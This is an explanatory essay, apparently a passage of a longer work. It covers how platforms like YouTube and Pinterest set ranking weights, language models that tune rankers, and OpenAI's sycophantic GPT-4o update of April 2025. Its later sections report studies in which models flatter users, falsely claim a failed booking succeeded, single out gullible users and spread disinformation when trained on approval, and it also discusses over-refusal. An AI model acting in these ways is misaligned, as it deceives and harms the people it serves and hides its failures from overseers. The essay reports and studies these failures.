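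Researchers have begun to replace the formula with a written instruction to a language model. In the 2024 tests by Carraro and Bridge, models such as ChatGPT could make lists more diverse but lost more relevance than traditional methods did. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on YouTube recommendations reconstructed from the viewing of 97 Americans. When the instruction asked only for personalization, the lists became more relevant but politically narrower. When it also asked for a wider range of views and less conspiratorial or extreme content, exposure to such content fell substantially. The lists lost some relevance but still scored better than YouTube's own order on the study's measures, such as how high a list places videos similar to the one the person watched next. No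 users saw the reordered lists, so the study can't show whether people would have watched the recommended videos.

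## Pinterest and others: how ranking weights are set now

Most large platforms still rank with a formula whose weights someone has to choose. Pinterest's standard weights for its home feed are 91.6 for a predicted save and 9.1 for a predicted view of related Pins, which people see after opening a Pin. According to Zhou and colleagues, these two predictions make up almost 90% of the total score. Nothing about a save itself determines its weight, so engineers usually choose weights by analysing old data, testing a few candidates on users and picking the results they like best.

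### Why weights are hard to choose

Setting new weights often takes weeks or months. By the time they launch, engineers may have retrained the ranker, and the weights may no longer suit its predictions.

Testing every combination of weights isn't practical. Two weights with seven possible values each make 49 combinations, and five make 16,807. Each test also has to be long. Participants in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the long term* said a ranking change can take about a month to show half of its eventual effect on daily users. If half of the remaining effect appears each month, a two-week test captures only about 28% of the total.

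Records of ordinary use give biased estimates, and even a collection of past experiments can mislead. Chance may put a few more heavy users in one group, which then has both more clicks and more return visits. Across hundreds of small experiments, clicks will seem to cause return visits even if none of the changes had any effect. One remedy is to randomly split each experiment's users in half, then compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on return visits in the other.

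A real relationship between two metrics can also break once a team exploits it. Suppose past changes that raised activity on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team could raise day 7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would have no reason to expect day 60 activity to rise too.

Recent systems mostly leave this long-run question to people. They automate the narrower task of finding weights that meet a target someone has already chosen.

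### YouTube's automated constraints

YouTube's engineers were tuning weights by hand in 2019. The company now sets some of them with a method called automated constraint targeting, which Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *ACT*. Engineers choose a primary objective, such as predicted long-term satisfaction, and a minimum for each secondary metric. The software then looks for the weights that

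minimize w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ², subject to Sᵢ(w) ≥ minimumᵢ for every secondary metric i

Here Sᵢ(w) is the level of metric i when YouTube ranks with weights w. If every weight is 0, YouTube ranks by the primary objective alone, so the smallest weights that meet the minimums change that ranking least.

To estimate Sᵢ(w) without a new A/B test, YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidates in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests and records what viewers do. For each set of trial weights, it calculates which video in each pair would have scored higher. If the metric is likes, the estimate is the share of these higher-scoring videos that viewers liked.

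Suppose the minimum is 5 likes per 100 videos shown, and weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give estimates of 4.6, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3. The software picks 1, the smallest weight that meets the minimum. It repeats the search regularly, for instance daily, so if a retrained ranker reaches 5.2 likes at a weight of 0, the weight drops to 0. YouTube also runs a separate search for each experimental version of the ranker. Otherwise a new version might appear to raise satisfaction only because it had let another metric fall.

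In a live test, Chang and colleagues used a version of the ranker that they knew would lower one secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with automated targeting. The smaller drop is still larger than the change from routine retraining, which is only about 0.8%. The estimates from random pairs had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual changes in 100 past A/B tests, so some error is expected.

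The software chooses the weights to meet minimums that people set. The choice of minimum matters more than it may seem, because the method gives no credit for exceeding one. A team that would gladly trade a little satisfaction for many more likes has to raise the minimum for likes.

### Pinterest's controller

Pinterest's weights used to be the same for everyone. Zhou and colleagues built a controller that sets the two largest weights for each request, using the person's profile and recent actions, the time, and the type of device.

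To collect training data, Pinterest gives 1.25% of requests a random pair of weights. The weight on saves takes one of seven values from 10 to 200, and the weight on related Pins one of seven from 1 to 30. Pinterest records whether the person saved anything and whether they saw any related Pins. A neural network learns from two weeks of these records to predict both outcomes for any request and any of the 49 pairs. The controller then picks the pair with the highest value of

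α × P(sees a related Pin) + (1 − α) × P(saves a Pin)

The controller multiplies the chance of a save by 1 − α and the chance of a related-Pin view by α, where α is between 0 and 1, and adds the results. Suppose one pair of ranking weights gives a 12% chance of a save and a 20% chance of a related-Pin view, and another gives 10% and 30%. If α is 0.1, the totals are 0.128 and 0.120, so the controller picks the first pair. If α is 0.3, they are 0.144 and 0.160, so it picks the second.

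Pinterest can change α without retraining the network. To estimate the effect of each setting, the team tried 25 values of α on another week of random records. For each value, they averaged what people did on only the requests where the random pair matched the controller's choice. They then discarded every setting that another one dominated, which left a Pareto frontier from which staff could choose settings to test on users.

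The first live test ran for two weeks, with 1% of home feed traffic for each setting. A successful session is one with at least one key positive action. All changes are relative to the fixed weights:

| α | Saves, predicted | Saves, actual | Related-Pin views, predicted | Related-Pin views, actual | Successful sessions, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% | −0.09% |
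| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% | +0.13% |

The setting that raised saves most did worst on successful sessions, although the differences are small. The team also checked whether the controller had merely found better weights for everyone. When they applied the controller's average weights to every request, saves fell by 0.24% and successful sessions rose by only 0.02%. In the same comparison, the controller itself raised saves by 0.12% and successful sessions by 0.11%. The benefit seems to come from fitting the weights to each request.

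The predictions put the three settings in the right order, and Zhou and colleagues report correlations of about 0.99 between predicted and actual changes. But each correlation rests on only three points, and predictions can correlate highly with results and still be seriously wrong. In a second test, α depended on how active people were. For the least active group, the correlation for saves was 0.929, yet under the balanced setting saves were predicted to rise 3.12% and instead fell 1.42%.

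People at Pinterest make the final decision by choosing α after seeing the available trade-offs, and they can return to the fixed weights by changing a setting. The controller's main limitation is that it uses only what happens within one request, so a pair of weights that slowly drives users away could still look good.

### Which signals deserve weight

A company can't use either method to decide which objectives to include. The best public evidence on that decision comes from a workshop of seven platforms, which Cunningham and colleagues summarized. Most of the ten authors have worked on ranking systems, including four who were then at Pinterest or LinkedIn. They could draw on companies' unpublished experiments, but outsiders can't check many of their conclusions. People who build ranking systems may also be inclined to view those systems favorably.

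Ranking by predicted engagement clearly raises retention compared with a chronological feed. Several platforms kept groups of users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users used the product much less. In one Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. Like the 2020 election experiments, these tests compared complete rankers and did not measure any effect on what publishers produce.

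Participants thought engagement was a better sign that someone would stay if it took more time, effort or intent, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following an account. Facebook reasoned similarly in 2018, and much of the resulting engagement was arguments, because people also put effort into responding to posts that matter to them but that they aren't glad to see.

Participants also generally believed that many quality signals raise long-term retention further, and Facebook's quality-signal holdout suggests the same. Surveys about individual items may help too, and five of the seven platforms already used them. Platforms survey a random sample, so the answers don't come mainly from the few people who click and comment most.

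YouTube and other platforms have to predict most survey answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. They can still be useful across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook also used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political content, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

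Some platforms found that predicted survey answers were associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by these predictions helps. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) later provided a little evidence. It reports that in a live test, training a short-video ranker on questionnaire answers raised retention, watch time and reported satisfaction. The test lasted seven days, so it can't show whether the gains persisted.

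People can also use a platform's controls to say what they want to see, but on most platforms only a few percent do. Defaults matter far more. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. The few signals people do give are still informative. Facebook trained a model on actions such as closing a post with the "X" in its corner, and using the model's predictions in ranking reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

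### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Platforms can also learn more from engagement by looking at who it comes from. Several have found that posts that appeal to a varied audience tend to be of higher quality. A person may like a political post because it is good or because it helps their side. If people on both sides like it, partisanship is a less likely explanation.

A simplified model shows how this works. Suppose each person's approval of a post equals its quality plus its slant if they are on the side it favours, or its quality minus its slant if they aren't:

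| | Quality | Slant | Approval, favoured side | Approval, other side | Average if 90% of the audience is on the favoured side | Average with the sides weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan post | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Informative post | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary average is higher for the partisan post because most of its audience agrees with it. Counting both sides equally cancels out the slant, so the score reflects only quality.

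Facebook found in a 2020 study that comments that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be much better, with more helpful and respectful language. Twitter used the same principle to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts, and its researchers found that the chosen notes were more helpful and better at correcting false information. The method can fail when both sides share a false belief, and it gives a low score to an accurate post that one side hates. The platform also has to work out which divisions matter for a given subject.

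### Language models that tune rankers

Ordinary tuning software needs a numerical target, but a language model can work from goals stated in words. On Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos, Google's Gemini models now propose settings for several stages of the pipeline, including the ranking weights. According to *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the prompt describes each setting, the most important metrics and the results of past tests. One Gemini agent proposes new settings and gives a reason for each, and a second agent rejects the weaker proposals. A person reviews the rest before an A/B test begins, and the test results go into the next prompt.

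In live tests, new re-ranking settings raised a diversity metric by 3.43% and two engagement metrics by 0.21% and 0.29%. At the stage before ranking, the engagement metrics rose by 0.75% and 0.90%, but by less than 0.3% when the team left out the second agent. Google doesn't say what the metrics measure, so outsiders can't judge whether users were better off.

Kuaishou gave its agent more freedom. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses records of past experiments to design changes to shopping recommendations and revises them after each live test. It rates each result by the gains in its main metrics minus a penalty for any fall in a guardrail metric. Human experts can block a proposal that threatens the system, but they don't change the agent's strategies or judge their benefits.

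The agent's second strategy raised the value of goods sold by 2.566%, but all four guardrail metrics fell slightly. With the fifth strategy, after eight days, the gain was 4.829% and all four metrics had risen slightly. Experts had reached a 2.679% gain in 14 days. The agent's advantage is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap (2.38% to 7.27% for the agent and −0.22% to 5.58% for the experts), and the guardrail changes were small enough to be due to chance.

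A bigger concern is that each of the agent's tests lasted only one or two days. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results worse, people at first put more effort into their searches and only gradually began to visit less often. An agent trained on such short tests could learn to make that kind of change, and do so faster than a human team.

*Weight Coding* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest let an agent directly edit the weights of a neural network that retrieves candidates for image search. These weights are the network's internal parameters, not the weights in the value formula. Engineers first asked the agent to improve retrieval for all kinds of engagement. In live tests of six edited versions, long clicks on candidates from this network rose by 37% to 97%, but saves fell in five of them. Engineers then changed the target to favour saves, which rose by 8.4%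 to 10.7% while long clicks fell by 15% to 25%. Some of the gain was engagement that shifted from Pinterest's other retrieval sources, so the effect on the whole site was probably smaller.

The team also found a flaw in its offline test. To check whether a Pin that someone had engaged with ranked in the top ten, the test counted how many other Pins scored strictly higher. An edit that made Pins look alike to the model raised the result from 0.626 to 0.639, because tied Pins didn't count as higher. The team added a stricter version in which ties count against the model. Engineers set the agent's goals and approve each launch, but they could approve a useless edit if a flawed test gave it a higher score.

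### Language models that score items

Other companies use language models to judge the items themselves. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a month-long live test in which a language model reordered property listings. Clicks rose by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%. The increase in visits is more convincing, since few people arrange to see a home just because the listing has a catchy title.

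Pinterest uses language models to evaluate search experiments, much as Google uses human raters. In an A/B test, a model rates the top 25 results for matched queries from the two groups on a scale of 1 to 5, and Pinterest gives more weight to results near the top (*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, 2025). This lets the company check relevance directly instead of inferring it from clicks.

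Language models could also make controls easier to use. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a live test of feedback options that a model writes for each person, instead of fixed ones such as "spam". People used the new options more, but the options alone did not significantly improve the feed. The feed improved when the system also removed or moved down posts that matched people's stated dislikes.

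A language model used for ranking also has preferences that nobody specified. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) tested models with a neutral prompt that gave them only the posts. The share of news and social-concern posts was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they picked than among those they didn't. They also favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. A company that replaced its formula with such a model would give weight to these qualities without having chosen to.

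Explicit instructions help, but they work better on some models than others. Ghasemian and colleagues measured how often a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above an ordinary one for people whose recent viewing leaned right. In YouTube's own order, this happened 48% of the time. When the researchers asked models only to personalize the order, the rate rose to 61% and 62% with two models and stayed near 50% with a third. When they also asked for less conspiratorial or extreme content, it fell to between 24% and 43%.

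These figures depend on which videos another language model labelled as conspiratorial or extreme. When checked against human labels, that model found 88% of such videos, but 38% of the videos it flagged were false alarms. The two main human annotators also often disagreed with each other. If a platform demoted videos using labels with the same error rate, people would consider more than a third of those videos acceptable.

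## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and training on user approval

Pinterest can undo a bad choice of weights by changing a setting, but a chatbot's developer usually has to replace the model. OpenAI had to do this in April 2025, four days after it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two statements about the episode.

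### A reward for being liked

OpenAI's fuller statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company makes such updates. Engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one model. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published principles for its models, and whether users like them.

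The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the resulting increase in sycophancy.

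An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one:

| | Main reward | Predicted approval | Total if approval has weight 0.2 | Total if approval has weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.05 |

Training makes the honest answer more likely at the lower weight but the flattering one more likely at the higher weight, even though the main reward is the same. Small changes can also add up. At the lower weight, the honest answer scores 0.10 higher. Two further changes that each shift the scores by 0.06 towards flattery would do no visible harm if OpenAI tried them one at a time, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead.

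OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its account doesn't give the reward weights or compare versions of the model trained with and without the new reward. Employees gave a simpler explanation to the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former staff. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the new model and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

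The role of memory is less clear. OpenAI had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this was generally true. Researchers at Penn State and MIT have since followed 38 people who used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. According to Penn State, they found that stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree in long conversations.

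### What the checks showed

OpenAI put the new model through several checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Favourable |
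| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | None in the launch process |

The gap in the last row is hard to excuse because OpenAI's published principles discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

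The A/B test was also a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to judge it, so a good result partly confirmed that the training had raised those ratings. Facebook's metric for meaningful interactions had the same weakness.

OpenAI employees describe a more specific warning from testers than the company does. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Three of them said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

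OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores and a favourable live test because some testers had misgivings they couldn't quantify. It launched the update because the people who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. To limit the damage, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) late that night. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

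In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode was too short to show whether that was the problem. The complaints came within days from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Nobody knows whether the average person would have tired of the flattery in a month. At Bing, queries and revenue went up because searches were failing, but OpenAI's test may have measured quite accurately what people preferred. If so, the mistake was treating that preference as enough.

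### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' judgement even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its first statement also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and let people choose among several default personalities.

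The first promise resembles a guardrail metric, except that it has no fixed margin. Testers can therefore object to something nobody has thought to measure, but OpenAI also has more room to overrule them when the metrics are good, as it did in April.

Restoring an older model didn't remove the sycophancy either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. It was choosing between whole models that differed in both skill and sycophancy.

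### Return visits as a measure of success

The Times also reported that by April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred answers from the version that became the April update and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong said the company builds ChatGPT to help people thrive and reach their goals, and pays attention to return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." Bing counted sessions per user for much the same reason. But people may also return to a chatbot because it is pleasant to talk to, and a count of visits can't distinguish that from usefulness.

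Some evidence suggests that heavy use isn't always a good sign. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse off. Even so, a team rewarded for daily use would count some of the people doing worst among its successes.

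The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases aren't limited to the few days of the April update, and they can't show how often such crises happen or how much the chatbot contributed.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts found it safer, but some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people and that competition had never been stronger. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose ChatGPT's personality. This satisfies people who want a warmer assistant, but it may be worst for those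 who most want agreement.

### Whether people prefer agreement

Rewarding approval would be harmless if people always liked the most useful answer best. Several experiments have tested whether they do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the largest.

The first part measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done. In the comparisons with human advice, the models did so 49% more often than people. (The figure seems to be in percentage points, because a preprint of the study plots its results as differences from the human rate.) The first part also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

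One of the models in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The behaviour was therefore already widespread before the April update, which made it obvious enough for people to complain.

The second part consisted of three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one of them, 800 people each described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it over eight rounds. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". For the rest, it treated them as the opposite. Differences are for the agreeing chatbot compared with the disagreeing one:

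| Participant's rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| I was in the right | +25% |
| I intend to apologize or make amends | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +9% |
| Likely to use it again for similar questions | +13% |

Participants thought the two chatbots were equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). The agreeing chatbot seldom told people outright that they were right. It tended to use neutral, academic language, which may be why they didn't notice it was agreeing with them. This is a problem when user ratings serve as a training reward, because people won't give a lower rating for a fault they haven't noticed.

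The main weakness is that the comparison chatbot condemned people's behaviour instead of giving balanced advice, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of being scolded. People said they would come back, but nobody checked whether they did.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people picked a relationship problem that was bothering them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful replies.

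The default model had much the same effects as the validating one. So the ordinary product was already closer to what people enjoyed than to what made them feel they had learned. But the experiment covered only one conversation on one kind of problem, and feeling that you have learned something is only a proxy. Hall and Hart didn't test whether anyone made a better decision.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance, and 45.4% chose one of the other two. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up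 rating does not distinguish between these reasons.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one was empty, and two asked for mild or strong sycophancy. They ran each version through published tests, then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The accuracy column shows how often the model gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one:

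| Instructions | Accuracy after repeated pushback | Accepts the user's framing | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 20.3% | – |
| None | 59.6% | 50.5% | +0.64 |
| Mild sycophancy | 44.7% | 58.8% | +0.47 |
| Strong sycophancy | 8.7% | 71.6% | +0.52 |

People were least satisfied with the most accurate version, and they also trusted it less than the version without instructions. The lower rows may be more worrying for anyone who trains on approval, because accuracy fell from 59.6% to 8.7% across the last three versions while satisfaction didn't differ significantly. In that range, training on approval wouldn't push a model towards flattery or away from it. If another part of training pushes the model towards agreement, as OpenAI thinks the combined changes did, user ratings may not reveal it.

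Participants never saw the accuracy test, so they didn't knowingly prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which change people disliked. If it was mostly the tone, a warmer way of disagreeing might close the gap. In a second experiment, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions, so sycophancy did no measurable harm on this easy task.

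### Training on simulated approval

These experiments show what people like, but not what a model learns when it is trained to be liked. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested that five months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, had it talk to the simulated users again, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

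What the model learned depended on what the users rewarded:

| Situation | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To say that the booking had succeeded |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
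| Asking about politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking case is the most general because it doesn't depend on any weakness in the user. Anyone who can't see that a booking failed will be pleased to hear that it worked.

At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that the model could exploit. For the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then limited such feedback to a minority of users, whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful desires, while treating everyone else properly.

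An average would barely show this. If a model misbehaves with exactly that 2%, a reviewer reading 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98⁵⁰). The groups most at risk in real use may be smaller still. After it released GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these signs. OpenAI would learn almost nothing about how the model treats these people from an A/B test of average ratings.

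The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety training only slightly reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original. OpenAI's decision to add sycophancy evaluations is sensible, but a good score on such a test wouldn't rule out this kind of behaviour.

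All of these results came from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the simulated feedback isn't representative of real people's. They argue that it is plausible for a small minority of users, and that a small minority is enough to produce the same behavior. Their weaker assumption is that the model can identify those users, which the user descriptions made easy in the experiment. Real people don't tell a chatbot that they are gullible, but one that remembers months of conversation may have plenty of evidence to infer it from.

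Companies can also train a model to win customers, votes or attention from people who never talk to it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The writer was Qwen3-8B, another small model. The audience was GPT-4o mini, which played 20 characters drawn from films and voted for the better of two texts. Training then made the winning kind of text more likely. A third model looked for harmful content:

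| Task | Gain | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models behaved this way even though they were instructed to stick to the facts. But the percentage increases look more alarming than the underlying rates. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* reports that the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, so more than 95% still contained none. The gain in engagement means that the audience preferred the trained model's posts to the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons.

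The study's audience was twenty film characters played by one language model, which is a poor substitute for the public. The characters may believe exaggerations that real customers would see through, or resist tricks that would work on people. The study is therefore better evidence that a model can learn dishonesty from an audience's choices, without being asked to, than of how much dishonesty a real company would get. But BuzzFeed's staff and the Polish party's campaigners, who had real audiences, described learning much the same thing from Facebook's formula.

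### Sycophancy in 2026 models

No single measure shows whether models have become less sycophantic since April 2025. The *Science* study tested its 11 models between March and August of that year, and companies have replaced most of them. For 2026, Naveed and Fain's results for GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions are among the most detailed, although it is a smaller model than the best ones now available:

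| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Gives the answer that matches the user's stated view (50% would be neutral) | 72% to 80%, depending on the subject |
| Praises work more when the user says they like it | 94.7% of comparisons that weren't ties |
| Tells both sides of the same conflict that they aren't at fault | 24.6% of 1,591 conflicts |
| Still correct after repeated pushback | 59.6% |

A single score would hide differences among these results. The model was more swayed by a user's liking for a piece of work than the two versions instructed to be sycophantic, which scored 91.6% and 90.4%. But it was far less likely than the strongly sycophantic version to tell both sides of a conflict what they wanted to hear. A developer who tested only one of these behaviours could fix it and leave the others unchanged.

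Other recent tests find that models give way when challenged. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London reported on 15 models that had answered questions about climate change correctly. When the researchers objected, all 15 abandoned a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) criticizes the report for not giving this experiment's results by model. Illingworth tried ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only one of the three gave way. That is too few conversations to rank the three, but it suggests that the most widely used models may differ.

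Developers seem to have made progress. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that enough pushback could get chatbots to repeat obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since that study, according to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026).

Plain instructions can also help. Lee describes a Georgia Tech study of 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut the number of answers affirming the delusions by 73.8%, and having the models also check their own answers raised the reduction to 77%. The study didn't include real people, and in Hall and Hart's experiment, people were less keen to return to the chatbot that challenged them.

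## Training language models to be both helpful and harmless

When a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, the harm falls mostly on them. If it gives them whatever they ask for, it can also help them harm others, so developers train chatbots to refuse some requests. This is hard because a dangerous request and an innocent one can be worded identically.

### One request, two errors

Someone might ask a chatbot which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, but a few may want to hurt someone, and the chatbot gets the same question from both.

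A language model asked about mixing bleach and ammonia gives harmful help if it explains how to produce as much gas as possible. But if it won't discuss the subject, someone who is about to pour bleach onto an ammonia cleaner gets no warning. Developers call the second failure over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

A model can avoid giving harmful help by refusing every request, and it can avoid over-refusing by answering every request. A developer who publishes only the rate of harmful answers, or only the rate of over-refusals, therefore tells people very little.

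### One reward model for both goals

In 2022, Anthropic trained a single reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers compare pairs of answers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The company's follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), explains that the team collected two separate sets of comparisons. For one set, workers judged which answer was more helpful. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful (red-teaming) and judged the answers for harm.

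A model trained on both sets of comparisons was much less harmful than one trained only on the helpfulness set. Bai and colleagues also report that the training improved scores on almost all their language tests and did not conflict with skills such as coding.

With this method, the balance between the goals depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind the developer collects. Suppose workers prefer a full answer to a refusal in 90% of comparisons when they judge helpfulness, but in only 20% when they judge harm. If the reward model can't tell which kind of comparison a request belongs to, it learns a mixture:

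P(answer preferred to refusal) = share of helpfulness data × 0.9 + share of harmlessness data × 0.2

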